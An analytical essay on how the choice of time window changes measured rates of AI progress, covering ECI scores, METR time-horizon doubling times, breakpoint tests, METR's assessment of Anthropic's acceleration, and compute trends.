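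Such pauses still happen. In the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, no model had beaten the score that Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June. The measured rate over those 12 weeks is zero, while the trend line rose by 3.3 points. In 2025, the measured rate was 2 points a year over the two months from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, and 27 points a year over the next two months, from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro. Most short windows can give estimates that are too low while their average is correct, as with jumps on a fixed schedule.

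If progress is accelerating, a long window underestimates the current rate because it includes earlier, slower growth. Suppose the growth rate rises by *a* points a year every year. The endpoint rate over a window of *T* years then equals the growth rate at the middle of the window, which is *a* × *T* / 2 below the current rate. A line fitted to evenly spaced readings gives the same result. If *a* is 4, the estimate is 4 points a year too low with a two-year window and about 0.3 points a year too low with a two-month window.

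In the ECI data, the record score rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 162.5 in June 2026, an average of 11 points a year, but the rate since September 2024 is 14 points a year. If the faster trend is real, the longer window understates the current pace by about a fifth, and adding older data would increase the error. In the worked example, random error shifts a two-year rate by 1.4 points, while acceleration causes that rate to understate the current pace by 4 points. Over two months, random error is about 50 times as large as the error from acceleration.

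## How does the doubling time of AI time horizons change with the window?

The measured growth rate of METR's time horizons depends on the window more than the ECI's does. The ECI has risen about 1.3 times as fast since September 2024 as over the whole window from March 2023. For time horizons, the slope since 2024 is about twice the slope over the whole record.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 in the paper's original data. METR has since published doubling times for three windows on two suites of tasks. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR reported them.

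| Window | 2025 suite (170 tasks) | January 2026 suite (228 tasks) | Slope on new suite / slope on old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 1.0 |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 1.26 |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 1.23 |

The slope depends more on the choice of window than on the choice of tasks, at least between the longest window and the shortest. The slope since 2024 is 1.8 times the whole-record slope on the 2025 suite and 2.2 times on the January 2026 suite. Switching from the 2025 suite to the January 2026 suite makes the slope about 1.25 times as steep in the two shorter windows.

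The evidence for a window effect was weak on the 2025 suite because the confidence interval for the doubling time from 2023 onward included 196 days, the estimate for the whole record. On the January 2026 suite, the interval no longer includes that estimate. But METR calculated these intervals by resampling tasks and test runs, not models, so they don't reflect chance differences in which models fall inside a window, which matter most when the window is short.

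The doubling time falls further as the window gets shorter. In February 2026, after METR added Claude Opus 4.6, the blog *AGI Progress Journal* listed METR's doubling times as 183 days for the whole record and 123 days since 2023. The blog's own fits gave 100 days since 2024 and 45.5 days for the last six months. All four figures predate 3 March, when METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

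The latest figure comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which uses a new suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that time horizons in this update double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Faisal gives no start date for the window, which makes the figure harder to compare with earlier ones. It would be a speed-up from the 131 days for 2023 onward but a slowdown from the 89 days for 2024 onward.

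News reports often omit the time window used to calculate a doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's original plot at four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months matches the later estimate for 2023 onward. A reader who compared four months with the latest figure of 3.6 months would miss most of the change from the original seven.

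### How new scores for old models changed the slope

METR's two fits for 2023 onward used different sets of models, so the new tasks might not be what changed the doubling time. To check this, we can compare six models with scores on both suites (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5, o3, GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-4). Fitting a line to their scores gives a doubling time of 172 days on the 2025 suite and 137 days on the January 2026 suite. METR's own figures show almost the same drop, so the choice of models explains little of it.

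Most of the drop comes from lower scores for the two GPT-4 versions, both released in 2023. Changing only those two scores, and keeping the old ones for the other four models, shortens the doubling time from 172 days to 145. Higher scores for the later models account for the remaining eight days. The lower GPT-4 scores therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the increase in slope.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimated ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It also changed its testing software, which it found explained only a small share of the changes.

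The new scores also made the doubling time depend more on where the window starts. The three oldest models kept their old scores, while GPT-4's score fell and the newest models' scores rose. The slope over the whole record stayed the same, but the trend became flatter up to GPT-4 and steeper after it.

Changing the tasks has the largest effect on very short windows. Between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, the doubling time was about one year on the 2025 task suite and about 16 years on the January 2026 suite. Changing the tasks can also turn an apparent acceleration into an apparent slowdown. On the 2025 suite, the doubling time fell from 204 days between o3 and GPT-5 to 102 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. On the January 2026 suite, it rose from 137 to 188 days over the same two windows.

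### Windows of similar length

Dividing the record since March 2023 into consecutive windows helps separate the effect of a window's length from that of its position. The record can be divided into three windows because METR's comparison of its testing software includes scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

| Window | Length | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
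|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to May 2024) | 426 days | 554 days | about 830 days |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (to February 2025) | 287 days | 110 days | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (to November 2025) | 273 days | 115 days | 113 days |

On both suites, progress was slow until GPT-4o and several times faster afterwards. The windows differ far too little in length to explain this. METR's interval for GPT-4o on the new suite runs from three to ten minutes, and even at ten minutes the doubling time would be 281 days before its release and 111 days after. The 2024-onward window gives a high rate mainly because it leaves out most of the slow period.

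The table does not show a further speed-up in 2025. The doubling time is 80 days in the middle window and 113 days in the last one, but the difference disappears if GPT-4o's true time horizon was ten minutes. On the 2025 suite, the two windows have almost the same rate. Ryan Greenblatt found faster growth in 2025 than in 2024, but he divided the record by calendar year, so his figure for 2024 included more than four months before GPT-4o.

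### Two models released 73 days apart

A window can contain as few as two models. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released 73 days apart, the time horizon rose from 5.3 hours to about 12 hours. That is a 2.25-fold increase, or 1.17 doublings, so the doubling time over this window is 73 / 1.17 = 62 days.

The time horizon did not grow at all from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 if the true value for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, the low end of its 95% interval. If it is 66 hours, the high end, the time horizon grew 12.4-fold and doubled every 20 days. This range treats the score for Opus 4.5 as exact, although its own interval runs from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. The two scores share some error because both models attempted the same tasks, and that shared error would cancel in the comparison.

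The two scores are compatible with all of METR's longer-run trends. Starting from 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 would be predicted to reach 6.9 hours if the doubling time were 196 days, 7.8 hours if it were 131 days, and 9.4 hours if it were 89 days. All three predictions lie well inside the interval. A doubling time of 62 days is therefore not evidence of a new trend, because METR's tasks cannot measure the difference between it and the longer-run trends.

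The interval is so wide because the suite has too few hard tasks. Cotra counted 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved all but five of them at least some of the time. METR (2026) adds, in a research note on its modelling assumptions, that no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice that, so it depends on extending the fitted curve well beyond the data.

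Comparing models that two companies released days apart can give an implausibly short doubling time. On the 2025 suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 173 minutes, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five days later, had one of 289 minutes. This implies a doubling time of about a week. METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons are not precise, and gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on that suite as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

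### Does the trend depend on METR's statistical model?

METR's method assumes that the log odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with data on 26 AI models. Their baseline was a version of METR's model in which success falls equally steeply for every AI model. They compared it with two alternatives:

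- The first replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, which can bend but never lets longer tasks become easier.
- The second also estimates a separate difficulty for each task. It allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts at the same task.

Repeated attempts at the same task were much less independent than the baseline assumes. If they were independent, an AI model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

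To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They repeated this for each group and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both alternatives predicted better than the baseline by all 12 measures.

They find the estimates fragile between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, but they do not challenge the exponential trend. For six AI models with time horizons of about two to 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Those models come from the early part of the 2023-onward window, so the estimates at its start are less reliable than METR's intervals suggest.

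Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests that this flat region doesn't explain the fast growth between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the time horizon went from five minutes to 60 and much of that range is easy to cross. Their second model also gives each AI model an ability score, on a scale where each one-point increase multiplies the odds of success on any task by the same factor. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to the baseline estimates of time horizons. The baseline fits one straight line across tasks of all lengths, which seems to average out most of the flat region. The change of pace in 2024 should therefore appear in the odds of success too, not only in human time.

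A more general objection is that neither scale measures capability itself. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. If that is right, a shorter doubling time shows that time horizons grew faster, but not that broader capability did.

The problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with the time a task takes humans beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again somewhere in that range, time horizons could double quickly there with little improvement in the models.

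### Is the trend the start of an S-curve?

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But both errors were calculated from the time horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted its curve to their logarithms, and Ge and colleagues note that the two fits are not directly comparable.

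The curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, in June 2025. On the 2025 suite, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the ceiling was only about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, scored 289 minutes on the same suite, although its interval included 200.

A ceiling of a few hours is no longer plausible, even if some of the recent growth in time horizons comes from the change of tasks. Faisal reports that in November 2026 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week is 40 hours, time horizons had grown 7.5-fold in the year since Opus 4.5, or doubled at least every 124 days.

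Ge and colleagues also proposed a version with two S-curves, which is harder to rule out. It multiplies the ability of the underlying language model by the benefit of reasoning. In their fit, the underlying ability grew fastest in November 2024, and the benefit of reasoning would grow fastest in June 2026. They proved that the product of several S-curves can grow exponentially at first, then more slowly, and finally level off after the last curve passes its midpoint. Continued exponential growth would require new breakthroughs.

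On this account, the 2024-onward window has a high rate because it covers the spread of one new technique, like a fossil series that covers a burst of evolution. The rate could fall once that technique stops improving. The 3.6-month doubling time does not show whether the rate has already fallen, because an average over a longer window could hide a slowdown since June 2026.

METR objects to fitting S-curves at this stage. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. What happened to the 200-minute ceiling supports this objection.

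### Other kinds of work

The doubling time may be different for work unlike METR's tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the time horizons themselves varied greatly. However, when Epoch AI separately tested for acceleration, it found acceleration on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success.

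METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in ability, but a single measurement cannot show how fast it is changing.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. The comparison uses time horizons at 80% success, which are shorter than those at 50%. Extending METR's trend with ECI scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

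Naam finds a difference in growth as well as a large difference in level, which alone would be compatible with equal growth. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

This is the most direct evidence that METR's doubling times may not apply to everyday research, but it comes from a window of about four months. With a doubling time of 131 days, a time horizon should grow 1.9-fold in that period. The measured growth would be only 1.1-fold if the first estimate were 25% too high and the second 25% too low, and 3.2-fold if the errors were reversed. Employees may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would make the internal time horizon grow more slowly than the models' ability.

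## Can a few months of data show that AI progress has sped up?

A few months of data can suggest a speed-up as easily as a slowdown. An analyst then has to decide whether one trend line still fits the whole record or the slope changed at some date. This question arose with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the apparent speed-up was only two months old. By November, a year of data was available to check the answer.

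### Fitting one line or two

The simplest description of a capability score y is a straight line, y = a + bt. A broken line adds one term:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t*).

Here t* is the breakpoint and c is the change in slope. The added term is zero before the breakpoint. After it, the score grows by b + c points a year, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b.

A broken line can never fit worse than a straight one, because setting c to zero turns it back into a straight line. A better fit is therefore not enough to show a change. Analysts often compare the two with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for extra parameters much as Hunt's score for fossil series does:

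BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + K ln n.

In this formula, n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared distances from the fitted line, and K is the number of fitted quantities. A lower BIC is better. K is two for the straight line and four for the broken one, which also needs values for c and t*. The broken line has a lower BIC only if its RSS is more than 26% smaller than the straight line's when there are 20 models, or 37% smaller when there are ten.

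Even this penalty can be too small if the analyst tried every possible date and kept the best, for the same reason that the fastest of many windows is misleading. To allow for the search, the analyst can simulate many records with a constant slope and realistic noise, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a break at least as large as the one in the actual data. Another option is to check whether a straight line or a line with a break better predicts models left out of the fit.

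To estimate how soon an analyst could notice a real change, suppose that progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, that a new record-setting model appears every two months, and that each score has a typical error of 2 points. Suppose also that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and when the change would have happened. If gᵢ is the gap between a new score and the old line, and τᵢ is the time since the change in years, the least-squares estimate of the extra slope is Στᵢgᵢ / Στᵢ², with a standard error of 2 / √(Στᵢ²). The table shows the range that would contain the measured slope ratio 95% of the time.

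| Months since the possible change | New models | Slope ratio if progress doubled | Slope ratio if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 to 2.7 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The ranges overlap almost completely after two months but not at all after six. Detecting a real speedup takes longer because the analyst has to estimate the old trend, usually has to find when it changed, and can't rule out a jump.

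### Detection trials on artificial data

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, tested how quickly that method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which the capabilities of AI models rose steadily and then accelerated, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rose at a constant pace. They generated benchmark scores from these histories and used a program to estimate the capabilities from the scores alone. They then fitted a line with one change in slope to those estimates, using the program to estimate when the change occurred. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

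With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. A fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold one.

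Ho and colleagues then repeated the exercise with histories that had no acceleration. The program still reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, not to prove them.

Such an alarm is weak evidence on its own. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate of progress has doubled, and that the program always detects a real doubling. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises the chance to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%, so it is still more likely than not that nothing has changed. At the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, the chance rises to 64%.

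### The break of 2024

On the real data, the program placed a break in April 2024. The capability of the best models rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set.

The search that found this break often finds a twofold break in artificial records that have none, so its result is weak evidence. Other evidence makes the break more convincing. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend from data up to September 2024, it slightly underestimated the next year's models. They had chosen that date as a hard case because reasoning models appeared right after it. Epoch AI also found a break in METR's time horizons, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. The two measures aren't fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and both depend heavily on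 programming tasks.

The fitted break falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Reasoning models could still have caused the change if they also made the score jump. The two fitted segments must meet, so if the score jumps and then grows faster, the fitted line has to bend before the jump. On the ECI's scale, the slopes before and after the break are about 8 and 15 points a year. If reasoning models raised the score by 3 points in September 2024 and also sped up its growth, the two lines would cross 3 / (15 − 8) years earlier, which is about five months, in April. A fitted breakpoint can therefore be a poor guide to when the cause arrived.

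### Four measures and eight curves

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, from April 2026, relied on prediction instead of a threshold. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark.

| Curve | Formula or description | What it implies |
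|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A possible jump and a possible change of slope |
| Broken line | One breakpoint, if BIC favours it | A possible change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Slope rises by the same amount every year |
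| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Continuing acceleration |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Slope itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted the scores of later models. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

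The single line predicted less well than an alternative on three of the four measures. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best. It has a jump when reasoning models arrived, then a trend two to three times as steep as the one for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI did not need to search for a breakpoint, because this split depends on the type of model. But it drew up the curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have mattered, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have included such a curve. Epoch AI adds that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer.

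When two curves predict the data almost equally well, a single AI model can change which one comes out best. Epoch AI therefore left out each observation in turn, or each 10% block of days in the daily versions of the data, and checked whether a different curve came out best. For each measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the best one. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't show whether the speed-up was a single change or is still going on. A quadratic and a broken line may nearly match over two years of past data but give very different forecasts.

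Epoch AI draws straight lines between successive records, which keeps frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Frequent releases could still have distorted its test, because averaging prediction errors over models gives more weight to periods with more releases. A curve that fit a busy six months in 2025 could then score better than one that fit a quiet year before. To guard against this, Epoch AI also averaged the errors over days, so that a month counts the same whether it contains one release or five.

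WeirdML was the exception, as a single line best predicted its results. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those that companies have recently trained models for. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

### One benchmark with two answers

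The same experiments can show a sharp break or none, depending on how researchers score them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures "experimental research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The AI model under test proposes experiments for eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for every tested model, so the tested model's own coding ability doesn't affect the score. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best of them set the baseline.

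Jaffe and Sherburn scored 20 AI models, released between 2023 and 2026, in two ways. The compute multiplier is how many times less computing a model needs than the expert to reach the same score, so it is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20. The performance multiplier compares the final results, regardless of computing time, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

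| Measure | Doubling time, 2023 to December 2025 | Doubling time since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14 months | 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) |
| Performance multiplier | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

The slope of the compute multiplier became 4.7 times as steep, while the performance multiplier showed no acceleration.

Diminishing returns may explain part of the difference. Suppose that each doubling of computing time adds 0.25 to a score. Improving from 0.25 to 0.5 is then worth one doubling, from 0.5 to 1 is worth two, and from 1 to 2 is worth four. If each of these steps takes 14.6 months, the performance multiplier grows at a constant rate, but the doubling time of the compute multiplier falls from 14.6 months to 7.3 and then to 3.7. However, this would make the compute multiplier accelerate gradually, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn's data very closely fit two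 straight lines with a break between them.

The later trend also covers less than a year, and the estimates behind it are imprecise. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The top of that interval is almost two doublings above the bottom, which is about six months of progress at the new rate.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes the new trend continues.

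### Claude Mythos Preview, two months and one year later

Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave a slope ratio of 4.28 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, two months earlier, and 1.86 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, about four and a half months earlier.

The next model did not continue the steeper trend. The line through Anthropic's frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. When Anthropic extended that line, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, but Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was 1.0 point above it, within the normal scatter. If all of Anthropic's models had been improving at the two-month pace since February, Opus 4.7 should have been about seven points above the line. Opus 4.7 was not a frontier model, so its score is not evidence of where the frontier was heading, but it suggests that much of Mythos Preview's gain came from something particular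 to that model, such as its size.

A jump of 5.8 points on top of a steady trend of 13.6 points a year would give very different slope ratios depending on how much data had accumulated. In the table, the window opens just before the jump, and the slope is that of a straight line from the first point to the last.

| Length of window | Slope ratio after one jump | Slope ratio if progress doubled |
|---|---|---|
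| 2 months | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The jump and the doubling give the same ratio at about five months, so anyone asking in April which had happened had to wait until well after that to find out.

The comparison also depended on which trend the analyst used. Todd noted that Mythos Preview seemed to be on trend on the public ECI, but looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's version. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic scores. Ramez Naam had converted those scores to the public scale, which let analysts compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI and Google models as well as earlier Anthropic ones.

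METR's November assessment had a year of data from after the break. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, Bot Mutiny reports. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company.

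METR's slope ratio of 1.9 compares the year since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a range also reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This range reflects the uncertainty better than the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which comes from a single analysis and doesn't account for how the ratio varies between analyses. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

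The two-month ratio of 4.28 is higher than any of METR's estimates, and the ratio of 1.86 from the longer window is almost the same as METR's main estimate. The close match is partly luck, given how wide METR's interval is, and partly expected, since METR's year includes all the months that Anthropic had used. Still, an analyst in April who trusted the longer window would have been much closer to the rate over the whole year than one who trusted the two-month window.

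Accounts of METR's finding give different baseline periods. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) compares the year with the previous twelve months, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares it with the pace "a year ago". Bot Mutiny gives 19 months, which is a more cautious baseline because a longer window makes the earlier slope less noisy. If Anthropic's earlier progress was steady, the choice of baseline hardly changes the ratio.

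### A jump, or a faster pace?

METR's figure of 1.9 does not by itself rule out a single jump. Mythos Preview arrived about halfway through METR's year, and a jump in the middle of a window raises a fitted slope one and a half times as much as it raises the slope between the endpoints. A single jump of 5.8 points would therefore give a fitted slope ratio of about 1.6, which is within METR's 95% interval.

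The other models' scores are more informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change, but thinks METR's scores for unreleased Anthropic models make that account untenable. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9, whereas new data after a single jump should have lowered it.

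Unreleased models have no release date. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR instead used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Mixing the two kinds of date can distort the measured rate over a window as short as a year. If public models were dated by their release, three months after employees got them, and the newest model by its internal date, a window of 12 calendar months could contain 15 months of progress. The measured rate would then be 25% too high.

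### Catching up with OpenAI

METR gives two explanations for why the ratio falls to 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. One is that Anthropic's models had low early scores. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing them with other developers' models could hide some of Anthropic's real progress.

A third explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that took up METR's assessment in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the 2024 break in the ECI came mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled and its models then led the field, so the industry's trend was for a time nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress showed no such break in 2024 but sped up about twofold in late 2025, which is visible in the public ECI without any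 internal models.

Each company seems to have sped up once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice, which would have made it four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic sped up simply because it began training reasoning models at large scale, later than OpenAI did. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain the 2024 speedup, so a company can double its pace without much help from AI.

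The public ECI is consistent with this so far. The scale fixes GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The record score rose by about 15 points a year, close to the trend of 14 since September 2024. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 gives a range of 11 to 19 points a year, well below the 28 that a second doubling would bring. These scores leave out unreleased models and stop in June, so they would miss an acceleration that began later or affected only models still inside the companies.

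If AI agents now speed up research in general, OpenAI's trend should show a second break, because its researchers have capable agents too. But if Anthropic was only catching up by adopting a method that OpenAI already had, OpenAI's slope should stay the same.

### More computing power or AI-assisted research

More computing power could also make progress faster. Mythos Preview was probably larger than the Opus models, which would help explain its jump. But Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration over the whole year.

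METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. With a slope ratio of 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without its help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. This is compatible with part of nostalgebraist's argument, since reasoning training could have started the acceleration and AI-assisted research could have kept it going.

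Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. On a log scale, progress is the growth in training compute plus the growth in the efficiency of methods. If each contributes one unit a year, progress is two units a year. To double that to four while compute grows at the same rate, efficiency would have to contribute three units, so methods would have to improve three times as fast. If efficiency already contributes twice as much as compute, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of the change.

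Better methods depend on both experiments and researchers' labour. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, and the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. If only labour increases, it must grow four to nine times for methods to improve two to three times as fast. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and each later improvement takes more work.

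A tenfold increase in effective labour is a lot to attribute to AI. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is surprisingly close, but people have badly overestimated such effects before. Her own estimate depends on the assumed balance between labour and computing. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, AI would need to have helped much less. Progress would rise from 2 units to 2.8 and efficiency from 1 to 1.8, which would require about three times the labour (1.8²), before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

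### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its conclusions, but it says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. According to Cotra, the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, they cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

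Outsiders can therefore examine the AECI trend more closely than the explanation for it. They can check how the ratio changes with a different baseline or with other companies' models included. They can't check the 80% figure in the same way, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Brinsa reports that METR relied on Anthropic's records and on interviews, and that it neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. An error in Anthropic's own scores for those models could have carried over into METR's estimate.

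Anthropic's public and private statements already differed in August. In its public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

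The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters formally because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at doubled progress. Full access would not have removed the uncertainty in the estimates. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remained unsure how to combine it.

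## Do trends in computing power, efficiency and price depend on the window?

Data on the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, provide a second test of whether the measured rate depends on the time window. Researchers have estimated training compute for systems going back to the 1950s, and they measure it in arithmetic operations, a unit that stays the same across decades. Capability measures are less stable. For example, METR changed its tasks twice in 2026.

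### The 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used for prominent AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, so the two endpoints alone give the same rate.

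OpenAI chose 15 systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. It aimed for each estimate to be accurate within a factor of two or three. Because the trend spans so many doublings, a threefold error at one end would change the doubling time only to 3.1 or 3.7 months.

The choice of the last system mattered more. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to simulate games, and its total was far above the trend. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the window ends with GPT-3 in May 2020, the doubling time calculated from the endpoints rises to 4.9 months. Between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, it is 53 months.

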